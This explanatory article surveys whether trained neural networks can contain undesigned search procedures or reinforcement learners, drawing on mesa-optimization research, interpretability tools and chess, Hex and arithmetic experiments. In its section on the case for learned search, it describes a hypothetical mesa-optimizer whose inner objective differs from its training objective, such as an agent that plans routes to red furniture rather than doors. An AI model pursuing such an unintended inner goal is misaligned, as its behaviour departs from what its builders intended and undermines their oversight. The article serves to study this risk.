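# Whether trained neural networks can contain search procedures or reinforcement learners that nobody designed or noticed

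## What it means for a network to contain an algorithm nobody wrote

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure, run it on data or in a simulated environment, and keep the weights it produces rather than choosing them by hand. Modern chess programs and the language models behind chatbots depend on networks made this way.

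Training scores a network's outputs but doesn't specify how the network should compute them, so a trained network may carry out a step-by-step method that no programmer wrote. Many such methods, such as an edge detector in an image classifier, would worry nobody. Two kinds have drawn more attention. A search procedure generates possible courses of action and compares them before choosing one, and a learning algorithm keeps improving the network's behaviour after training has ended. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes an extreme case, in which a trained model contains a reinforcement learner that does tree search, and the people who trained the model don't know that either is there. The essay argues that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) is unlikely to arrive this way, and predicts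 that people will write the important learning algorithms themselves. Whether anything like the extreme case can happen at all is a separate question, and researchers can test parts of it on existing networks.

### Training, weights and activations

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. At each step, a program calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

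A toy network has a single weight w, which multiplies its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.05, w moves to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, w settles near 3.

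Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the same calculation applies to all of them without specifying a method. A billion weights can be set to get the answer right in a great many ways, rather than the single way possible with one weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour can run radically different computations. They write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call what training produces "neural algorithms", meaning series of steps, implemented by the weights, that turn an input into an output. "Algorithm" has that loose sense here and does not mean lines of code.

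The steps take place in the activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes on its way from an input to an output. Activations differ from input to input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over. In the example above, the 3 is a weight and the 6 is an activation. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed.

A feed-forward network runs through its layers once, in order, and carries nothing over to the next input. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in with the next input, which gives it a memory even though its weights stay fixed. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s in which researchers grouped a recurrent network's activations into distinct states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. The transformer, the design behind current language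 models, is feed-forward within a single pass. But a language model appends each word fragment it produces to its input and runs again, so the text it has already written serves as a kind of memory.

If a network gets better at a new task while its weights stay frozen, any second learning algorithm behind the improvement has to rely on something the network carries forward in its activations or its input.

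### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, training works by reward. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that total reward over time goes up. The difficulty is that an action may pay off only much later. A value function deals with this by estimating how much reward lies ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines the value of a state s under a policy π as

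V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the r's are the rewards the agent collects from s onwards while it follows π, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent does not have to wait for all those rewards before it corrects its estimate. After one step it has seen one reward r and arrived in a new state s′, which has an estimated value of its own. The temporal difference error, or TD error, compares the new information with the old guess:

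δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose V(s) = 0.5, the step brings no reward, the discount is 0.9 and V(s′) = 0.8. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. δ is positive, meaning the step went better than the old estimate implied, so the estimate should rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value of V(s) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives a more everyday example. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain, and now expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. Counting minutes in place of reward, with no discount, the TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10, and she can correct her first guess immediately. A method that waits for the final outcome can't correct the guess until she gets home after 43 minutes, 13 more than she first expected.

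Neither calculation needs a model of the environment, meaning something that predicts where an action will lead. Reinforcement learning is called model-free when the designers supply neither such a model nor a planner. The label describes only what the designers supply, so a network trained this way could in principle still learn a model of its environment.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the TD rule into the training code, and the rule changes the network's weights. A reinforcement learner inside the network would operate while the weights stay frozen. The activations would compute something that serves as the TD error δ, and the agent's later actions would change because of it.

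### Search, forwards and from both ends

A heuristic, such as "capture any undefended piece" in chess, maps features of the present situation to an answer without considering what would happen next. Search generates possible actions or sequences of actions, evaluates them, and chooses one based on those evaluations.

Search in games is usually tree search. Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent can answer A with C or D, and B with E or F. A value function scores the resulting positions from the player's side as 0.9 after C, 0.2 after D, 0.6 after E and 0.5 after F. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.5. The search therefore selects B, even though the highest-scoring position follows A.

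When the goal is known in advance, a bidirectional search can work forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two halves meet. Suppose a maze's entrance opens onto rooms A and B, A opens onto C and D, B opens onto E and F, and the exit lies beyond E. A search that only goes forwards, level by level, looks into all six rooms before it gets to the exit. In a bidirectional search, the backward half goes from the exit to E and then to B, which the forward half reached on its first step, so the route is complete without looking into C, D or F. The saving grows quickly with distance. With ten options at each step and a goal six steps away, a one-way search has about a million sequences to check, while two three-step searches have about a thousand each. The method suits mazes and box-pushing puzzles better than chess, which has too many possible checkmates to work back from.

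Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. It is weaker than search because it doesn't require comparing alternatives. Planning means forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and acting on the result. Researchers disagree about the exact boundaries between these terms, and some of their disputes over evidence are actually about definitions.

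### Search around a network and search inside one

Some well-known systems search because programmers wrote a search for them. One is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number estimating how the game will end. Ordinary code around the network runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as probable, and that have so far led to positions the network valued highly. The program then picks a real move according to how often the search visited each option. AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared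 with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat.

Nobody needs special tools to find that search, because it is in the source code. What remains uncertain is the network in the middle. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, Silver and colleagues trained it on the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the actual result of the game, p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the list that the tree search arrived at. (This π is a set of probabilities for one position, a narrower use of the letter than the policy above.) The second term pushes the network's immediate choice towards the choice that the coded search reached after many simulations. One pass through the network cannot run the coded search. It might imitate the results with a huge stock of patterns, or it might come to contain some smaller search of its own, and the loss would be equally low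 either way.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has the same arrangement. With the tree search switched off, its network can still choose moves directly, one pass per move. Any search that goes on within that pass is internal, and internal search is the kind at issue here. (A trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it is known as a mesa-optimizer.)

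### Three senses of "unnoticed"

People who talk about an algorithm that nobody noticed tend to conflate three claims. The algorithm may be unwritten, meaning no designer programmed it; unexpected, meaning the designers did not foresee that training would produce it; or undetected, meaning nobody has found it in the trained network.

People write almost nothing of what a trained network contains, so being unwritten does little to set an algorithm apart. Sharkey and colleagues say that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Whether an algorithm was unexpected depends on the people involved. A team that trains a network on many related tasks, hoping that it will pick up new ones quickly, does not write the resulting learner but does expect it. An algorithm can also go undetected for a while and be discovered later. Sharkey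 and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. No one had programmed that method, a person would more likely have used simple carries, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

So a finding can fit one sense but not another, and the hidden learner in the essay above would have to fit all three. Evidence for undetected algorithms has to be indirect, because any published example has already been detected. Such evidence could include how long a mechanism was present in a network that people were already using, or whether the available tools would have found it without someone knowing what to look for.

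### The tools for looking inside

Three common tools read a network's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns from now. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, which researchers hope people can name. The splitting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing activations in the language model GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of them reduced its prediction performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

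The other tools intervene in the network's computation. Ablation disables a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what stops working. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output a particular way. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. Patching any one of three early modules is enough to switch its answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner".

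Interfering with a network matters because a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely took this use for granted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a miniature network that adds three numbers. When the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, one internal unit holds the sum of the first two, 5, another holds the last number, 4, and another holds the total, 9. The output depends only on the unit that holds the total, so changing the 5 to 500 still gives an answer of 9. Yet probes read the 5 and the 4 perfectly, and from that one might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

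A powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself. On a chess network, it might calculate the coming move from the board position, which the activations naturally contain, and its accuracy would then be little evidence of what the network computes. Barez and colleagues describe one check, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. They also advise using the simplest probe that works.

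The more telling experiment for internal look-ahead is to find the activations that seem to represent a future move, alter them, and see whether the present move changes to match. But a network may hold the same information in several places, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the information was unused. An intervention that does change the behaviour may have captured only part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit, a set of interacting components, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour.

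## The case that training builds searchers and learners on its own

Researchers had arguments for expecting internal search before they had good tools for finding it. Most later writers respond to the version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective, and if it represents that objective explicitly. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did all the searching for a good design.

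Gradient descent is itself an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call a network it produces a mesa-optimizer if that network also searches ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). A learned learning algorithm could count too, since learning is a search for behavior that scores well. The best-known candidate is the reinforcement learner that Matthew Botvinick and colleagues reported inside a recurrent network.

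A mesa-optimizer has an objective that no programmer writes, called the mesa-objective or inner objective. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or to red things, and its scores would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that searches for red things would competently plan a route to the furniture. This possible mismatch is a large part of why AI safety researchers care whether networks search.

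### Why search might pay

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Gradient descent can do this narrowing in advance, but it then has to cover every situation the network might meet. A network that searches as it runs needs to narrow the options only for its current situation.

Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of narrowing for itself costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

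(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. To put made-up numbers on this, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of internal search cost 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search at all gets 100 bits for each one, while a network that puts everything into search gets only 20. With 100 situations, the network without search drops to 10 bits and the searcher still gets 20. At these prices, search pays once there are more than 50 situations.

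Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It depends most on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. In chess, "don't leave the queen undefended" is good advice in an enormous number of positions, so training doesn't have to instill it separately for each one. The more rules like this a task allows, the smaller N effectively becomes. The model also sets no upper limit on x, although a real network has only so much computing power when it runs, as they acknowledge in a note.

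A second argument is based on compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, but a procedure for solving mazes is short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze. Go and chess have far too many positions to list, but tree search guided by heuristics works across all of them. A third argument applies to any system that learns from human behaviour. People plan, so a network that predicts them well may need some machinery for planning, which it could then reuse to make plans of its own.

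The same paper also gives reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Developers usually use vastly more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favours heuristics worked out in advance, as does any penalty on running time. A coded search, like the one around AlphaZero's network, reduces the need for another inside it. Gradient descent may also have trouble building a search algorithm, because it moves in small steps, most of which have to lower the loss, and part of a search algorithm may not help. For example, a procedure that lists possible moves is useless until something evaluates them. Memory, however, makes learned search more likely because it gives the network more time to finish a computation. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

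### Search that can take any goal

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a broad range of possible goals and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it produces a different plan when given a different goal. Wentworth thinks it is wrong to picture search as generating complete plans more or less at random and throwing away the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow. Some of the scepticism about internal search comes from that picture.

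Retargetability is useful even to a system that has only one goal. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so the program can call itself to solve it. A search hard-wired to Seattle would need separate machinery for each leg. johnswentworth therefore argues that if training favours compact solutions to varied problems, it should favour one search module that the network can reuse.

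He cites people as evidence that such a thing exists. Within a couple of years, an acquaintance of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. The acquaintance did most of these things only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each. People also usually plan one part at a time rather than imagining one complete plan after another. For example, someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first finds a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be.

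Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. The essay argues that search can still be general because there are general methods for making heuristics. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve what is left. Without a maze's walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try first. Heuristics made this way depend on the surroundings more than on the goal, so "check the calendar first" works for a busy person planning either a workout or a holiday.

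This is a good reply to anyone who thinks search must mean brute force, but it is weaker as evidence about neural networks. Human versatility shows that evolution and a lifetime of learning can together produce general planning, but gradient descent on a fixed architecture is a different process. Even people may not use search much in daily life. In the discussion under a companion essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth himself says that most people mostly operate "out of cache".

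The companion essay makes a practical proposal called "retarget the search". If a network contains a retargetable search and a concept close to what its builders want, such as the user's intention, engineers could locate both and make the concept the search's goal. That would remove the problem of a mismatched inner objective, though the builders would still have to choose the right goal. One commenter objected that the best search programs are hard to redirect. Stockfish, for example, searches with heuristics and endgame tables made for winning, and the tables would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Another objection was that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in whatever proposed those plans. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, because a network could contain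 a real search that explains little of its competence.

### Does training favour short programs?

Much of the case rests on the claim that gradient descent is biased towards compact solutions. According to johnswentworth, if a method needs only a few of a network's weights, the others can take almost any value, so many settings of the weights implement that method and training is more likely to land on one.

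There is good experimental evidence for a bias of roughly this sort. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued for it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using functions with seven yes-or-no inputs. Each function is a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. Functions with simple, compressible lists turned up exponentially more often than complicated ones. They then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When they weakened the bias by starting from more widely spread weights, the networks did much worse on simple target functions.

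The experiments measured only the complexity of the answers, though. A lookup table and a search that give the same 128 answers are the same function, so the result doesn't show which of them a network will contain. A bias towards simple-looking answers also doesn't favour every short program. A pseudorandom number generator can be a few lines of code, but according to the 2018 paper, networks should fail to predict the output of a good one.

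Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at every training step, offers another route to compactness. In the comments on johnswentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov objected that weight decay selects for small weights, which needn't mean a short program. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that the two might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that this would be a crux for him. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a version of it. The theorem covers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision δ. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, then for long programs

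(smallest total weight size) / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂K

where the total adds up every weight's absolute value raised to a power p. For a program of about a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000, which is roughly the number of non-zero weights the network would need.

That strengthens the compression argument, but the theorem describes the best possible network, not the one gradient descent finds. Musat also studied networks with random weights, a case closer to the volume argument, and got partial, negative results. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training. Whether a program counts as short also depends on how description length is measured, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor has a bias towards simplicity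 under some such measure. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that nothing in a language model's training objective weights candidate programs by their length, but allows that a network could learn to do so.

### The cost of running the search

A program's length doesn't determine how long it runs. A program that tries every sequence of moves and keeps the best is very short, but it might not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

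A looped network can use the same weights for every step of a search, but an ordinary feed-forward network needs a separate copy of the step, with its own weights, each time. For example, a feed-forward network that extends routes one square at a time needs 40 successive copies of that step to reach an exit 40 squares away. Extra width lets it consider more routes at once but doesn't help with steps that depend on earlier ones, so depth limits how many successive search steps it can perform in one pass.

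For networks like these, circuit size is probably a better measure of compactness than program length, because a circuit has to include every operation separately. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Jacot that, under certain assumptions, relates the size of the weights in one common feed-forward design to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. If both are right, a bias towards small weights would count against search in a feed-forward network. Hubinger and colleagues call their conjecture speculative, but the compression argument still can't be extended from short programs to single passes without further work.

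Vendrov reached a similar conclusion. He became substantially more inclined to expect internal search because of Wentworth's point about general methods for making heuristics, but he thought the point about a search calling itself applied only to recurrent networks. Language models that write out their reasoning have a kind of loop through the text they produce. The compression argument is therefore stronger for them and for recurrent networks than for computation that has to happen within a single pass.

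### The evolution analogy

Evolution is the only process known to have produced a general planner without a designer. In Hubinger and colleagues' analogy, evolution is the base optimizer, the spread of genes is its objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers. People pursue food, company and comfort, which used to go along with having descendants, but some now choose not to have children. Plants, by contrast, follow heuristics that evolution fixed in advance. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

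Evolution faced an important constraint that gradient descent doesn't. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that a human genome holds less than a gigabyte. The neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so evolution couldn't write an adult's knowledge into the genes and had to supply a way of learning instead. Gradient descent, by contrast, sets every weight directly.

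The essay argues for a different analogy, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks corresponds to the trained network. The training code is then the counterpart of the brain's learning algorithm, and there is no reason to expect another learning algorithm inside the network. A second learner would have to solve the same problem again in a different way. Training would also do little to favor one, because the more a network has already learned, the less it gains from learning while it runs. The second learner would also be slow. If it needed a working memory, it might have to build one out of matrix multiplications, even though the computer already has memory chips.

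These are reasons to doubt that an undesigned learner would be the best route to very capable AI, but they don't show that training never produces one. Language models already contain a great deal of knowledge after training and still learn from examples within a single text, so having knowledge doesn't eliminate learning. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects a stronger use of the analogy, in which the inner learner improves much faster than gradient descent can improve the network, as human civilisation advanced much faster than evolution. That argument requires far more than the existence of an inner learner.

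### What the view predicts

A mesa-optimizer is defined by its internal structure, so good play can't confirm that a network is one. One testable implication of the arguments is that a network that searches should generally do better with more computing time, such as when a recurrent network gets a few extra steps before it must move. This improvement alone is weak evidence of search, because a heuristic that passes information across a board step by step would also gain from extra time.

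A searcher should also hold candidate plans in its activations, including some it later rejects, and something that works as a score for each. If a probe finds only the plan the network carries out, the network may be looking ahead without comparing alternatives. Editing the stored plan should change what the network does. Editing the goal is a harder test. A retargetable search should produce a sensible plan for the new goal, whereas a collection of heuristics tuned to the old goal would probably play badly. Researchers have taken these tests furthest on a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

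Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well with a realistic amount of computing power and no coded search, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

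## The case that there is no separate search or learner to find

A strong chess network may not need anything like a tree search inside it, because it might play well by recognising patterns, including patterns that a coded search found during training. A separate reason for doubt is that "search" may be too vague a word to identify any part of a network, in which case there may be no definite answer to whether a network contains one.

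### How a network absorbs the results of a search

Distillation means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, distilled a Monte Carlo tree search into an ordinary feed-forward network. The search played Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones, and it ran 10,000 simulated games before each move.

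The search keeps a count of how often its simulations tried each move. Suppose that in some position it tried move A 6,000 times, B 3,000 times and C 1,000 times. Dividing by 10,000 gives the network's targets, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training lowers the loss

−(0.6 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.1 log c)

where a, b and c are the probabilities that the network gives the three moves. If the network starts with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.99. It can fall no lower than 0.90, which it reaches when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. The AlphaZero loss contains the same term. Anthony and colleagues also tried training on the search's chosen move alone, but the network that learned from the full shares played better, probably because it lost little by confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally.

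From a search of 10,000 simulations, the network receives only a short list of numbers, well under a kilobyte, and not the tree itself. In chess, a search might repeatedly find that a rook can mate a king boxed in behind its own pawns, and so put most of its visits on a pawn move that gives the king an escape square. A network trained on those visit counts could learn to push the pawn whenever the king is boxed in, without representing the mate.

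After the network had trained on 100,000 positions, its top move still differed from the search's nearly half the time. Anthony and colleagues then let the network play and had the search label another 300,000 positions from its games, to correct it in situations it reached. The final network, using a single pass for each move, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

The teacher was fairly weak, since it finished its simulated games with random moves. The network also didn't make search redundant. When Anthony and colleagues used it to guide the tree search, the combination won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided search. Doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56 per cent. Programs such as AlphaZero run this as a loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how search improves the training targets and training improves later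 searches.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a far stronger teacher, Stockfish 16. They had it evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games, which gave about 15 billion values, and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict them. A program then plays whichever legal move the transformer gives the highest value. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero using 400 simulations a move. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorisation can't explain the score.

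The transformer was still weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and the teacher 2711, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 91 per cent. It also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it gave several moves the top score and switched between different ways to win. The training data contributed to this by rating every forced mate at 100 per cent, however long it took. In the same tournament, removing tree search lowered AlphaZero's rating by at least 478 points and Leela's by at least 440.

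More training can make up for some of this. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex and varied how much search each could use during play. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, a player with a hundred times the training could search one position and play as well as one that searched 225. Searching one position amounts to using the network's output directly. Jones had expected that adding search during play would take much less compute than adding training. But this was a small game, and his best networks matched perfect play, so more search could not improve them.

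Similar evidence comes from MuZero, a program that learns its own model of its environment and searches with it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed or altered parts of MuZero and found that search helped most during training, by producing better targets and more informative experience. Shallow search often did as well as deep search. The paper suggests that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning.

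So strong play without a coded search is poor evidence for or against search inside the network, because none of these experiments examined the network's internals. Ruoss and colleagues themselves take their result to mean that transformers can approximate general algorithms and aren't "mere" pattern recognisers. Deciding between these interpretations requires intervening on a network's activations, as researchers have since done with Leela's.

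### Skill made of many small rules

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* puts the heuristics view in general terms. A direct optimizer, such as a tree search, works out a response to each situation as it comes up. An amortised optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to solutions, so it does the work of finding solutions once, in training, and reuses the results. Given more time, a direct optimizer can look further ahead and do things it has never done before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its mapping carries over to new situations. The author, though very unsure, expects advanced AI to be mainly amortised with some direct optimization mixed in, as they think people are.

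A detailed example of such a mapping comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the components that mattered, and narrowed these down to about 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers. They matched 91 per cent of those neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely.

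No single rule of this kind can do subtraction, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers between 140 and 165. The only number all three favour is 158, the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They also looked at earlier stages in the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, and found the same kind of mechanism at every stage where it could do arithmetic reasonably well. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one.

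This finding counts against the argument that training favours compact procedures. Children learn a short, exact procedure for subtraction, but the models, despite being trained on a vast amount of text, ended up with thousands of overlapping rules that sometimes give wrong answers. However, these models read each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, so they couldn't easily access the digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues say models that read one digit at a time might give different results. The researchers also chose the categories of rules themselves, and these may not match how a network divides up the work.

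The same doubt applies to learning procedures that networks acquire in training. Suppose an agent plays many short games with two levers, one that pays out nine times in ten and one that pays out one time in ten, without knowing which is which. The rule "stay with a lever that has just paid, otherwise switch" wins half the time on the first pull and 82 per cent of the time on every later pull. An observer would see the agent's results improve within each game while its weights stayed frozen. This looks like learning from reward, but the rule estimates no values and computes no errors. It works because all the games are alike. A network that improves within an episode might be using a larger collection of such rules, fitted to the tasks it trained on.

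### How rules and search come apart

The reply to the heuristics view is that the two kinds of mechanism should fail differently when damaged. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons behind one rule, the model's accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and its accuracy on other problems fell by less. Disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A bag of heuristics should behave this way, because each rule contributes a little to the problems it covers.

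A search has parts that depend on one another. If a network represents several future positions and scores each of them, then raising the score of a move it would otherwise reject should make it play that move. Damaging the scorer should cause mistakes in otherwise unrelated positions where the right move depends on what happens later. The effect of damage would be less clear in a feed-forward network, which may need several copies of the scorer that could be damaged separately.

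Extra computing time should also help to distinguish search from a set of learned rules, but a feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so the nearest substitute is to compare networks of different depths. Ruoss and colleagues did this while holding the number of weights roughly constant. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 55, 41, 80, 81 and 80 per cent of the puzzles, respectively. They suggest that deeper networks may have room for more steps of an iterative computation such as search. That would fit the results, but so would a set of rules that build on one another. Neither explains well why four layers did worse than two.

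### Whether "search" picks anything out

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) tried to work out what researchers should look for inside a transformer, and ended by admitting that "we don't really understand the question." One difficulty is that the obvious definitions are too broad. For example, defining search as narrowing many possibilities to one would include an image classifier, which narrows an enormous number of possible pictures to a single label, but hardly anyone would say it searches.

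Search methods have little in common. A tree search lists moves and follows them forwards. Binary search, which finds a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly discarding half of what remains, starts with every option and never scores most of them individually. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single candidate. A search can go through actions, through desirable outcomes from which it works back to actions, or through places along the way, such as a doorway that every route through a maze must use.

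Search methods that can handle hard problems look even less like going through a list of options. NicholasKees and janus point to research on chess masters, who remember real positions better than novices do because they see a familiar group of pawns as one unit. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that compressed positions in a similar way could compare candidates even if none of them looked like a board or a move. Good players also think about threats. If the opponent is about to give checkmate, every acceptable move has to deal with that, so a player can discard most legal moves without considering them one by one. A probe that looks for candidate moves could miss a search that compares threats instead.

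The steps of a search, such as proposing an option, scoring it, combining it with another and discarding it, also needn't happen in one place. A network could do them in different layers or do several at once. Since a single pass has few layers, the network would probably have to approximate many of these steps with heuristics. It would then be hard to say whether it is searching with the help of heuristics or using heuristics that imitate a search. Even a full account of the calculation might not settle the question, because the same operation can be described in more than one way. For example, merging two options into one is the same as changing the first and deleting the second.

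One answer is to widen the definition to cover all of this, so that a search is any process that starts with some options, of whatever kind, and repeatedly changes them until one action is left. But then a thermostat would count too, since it "chooses" between heating and not heating. The chess program of Ruoss and colleagues generates every legal move, scores each one and picks the best. That is a one-move search on the usual definition, yet they describe the program as playing without explicit search. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* tries to separate processes that can try out options and compare them from those, like the thermostat, that simply act. He offers examples but says he has no precise formal statement of the difference. Researchers who study the insides of networks also don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be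 a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

Even if a network does search in some sense, the searching may be spread through it and mixed with rules. Engineers who follow the proposal to "retarget the search" may then find no separate goal to swap.

### What a narrower definition can test

Some cases are clear even though the boundary of search is vague. AlphaZero's coded tree search is a search and a lookup table isn't, even if thermostats are debatable. Researchers can write down a narrow definition before they look at a particular network, so that the network either meets it or doesn't. The definition might require at least two candidate plans, a score for each, and a change in behaviour when someone alters the scores. NicholasKees and janus similarly recommend working out what a search would need in a given type of network, then training networks on tasks such as mazes or chess, where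 searching should help. Looking for one step at a time, such as scoring, may be easier still.

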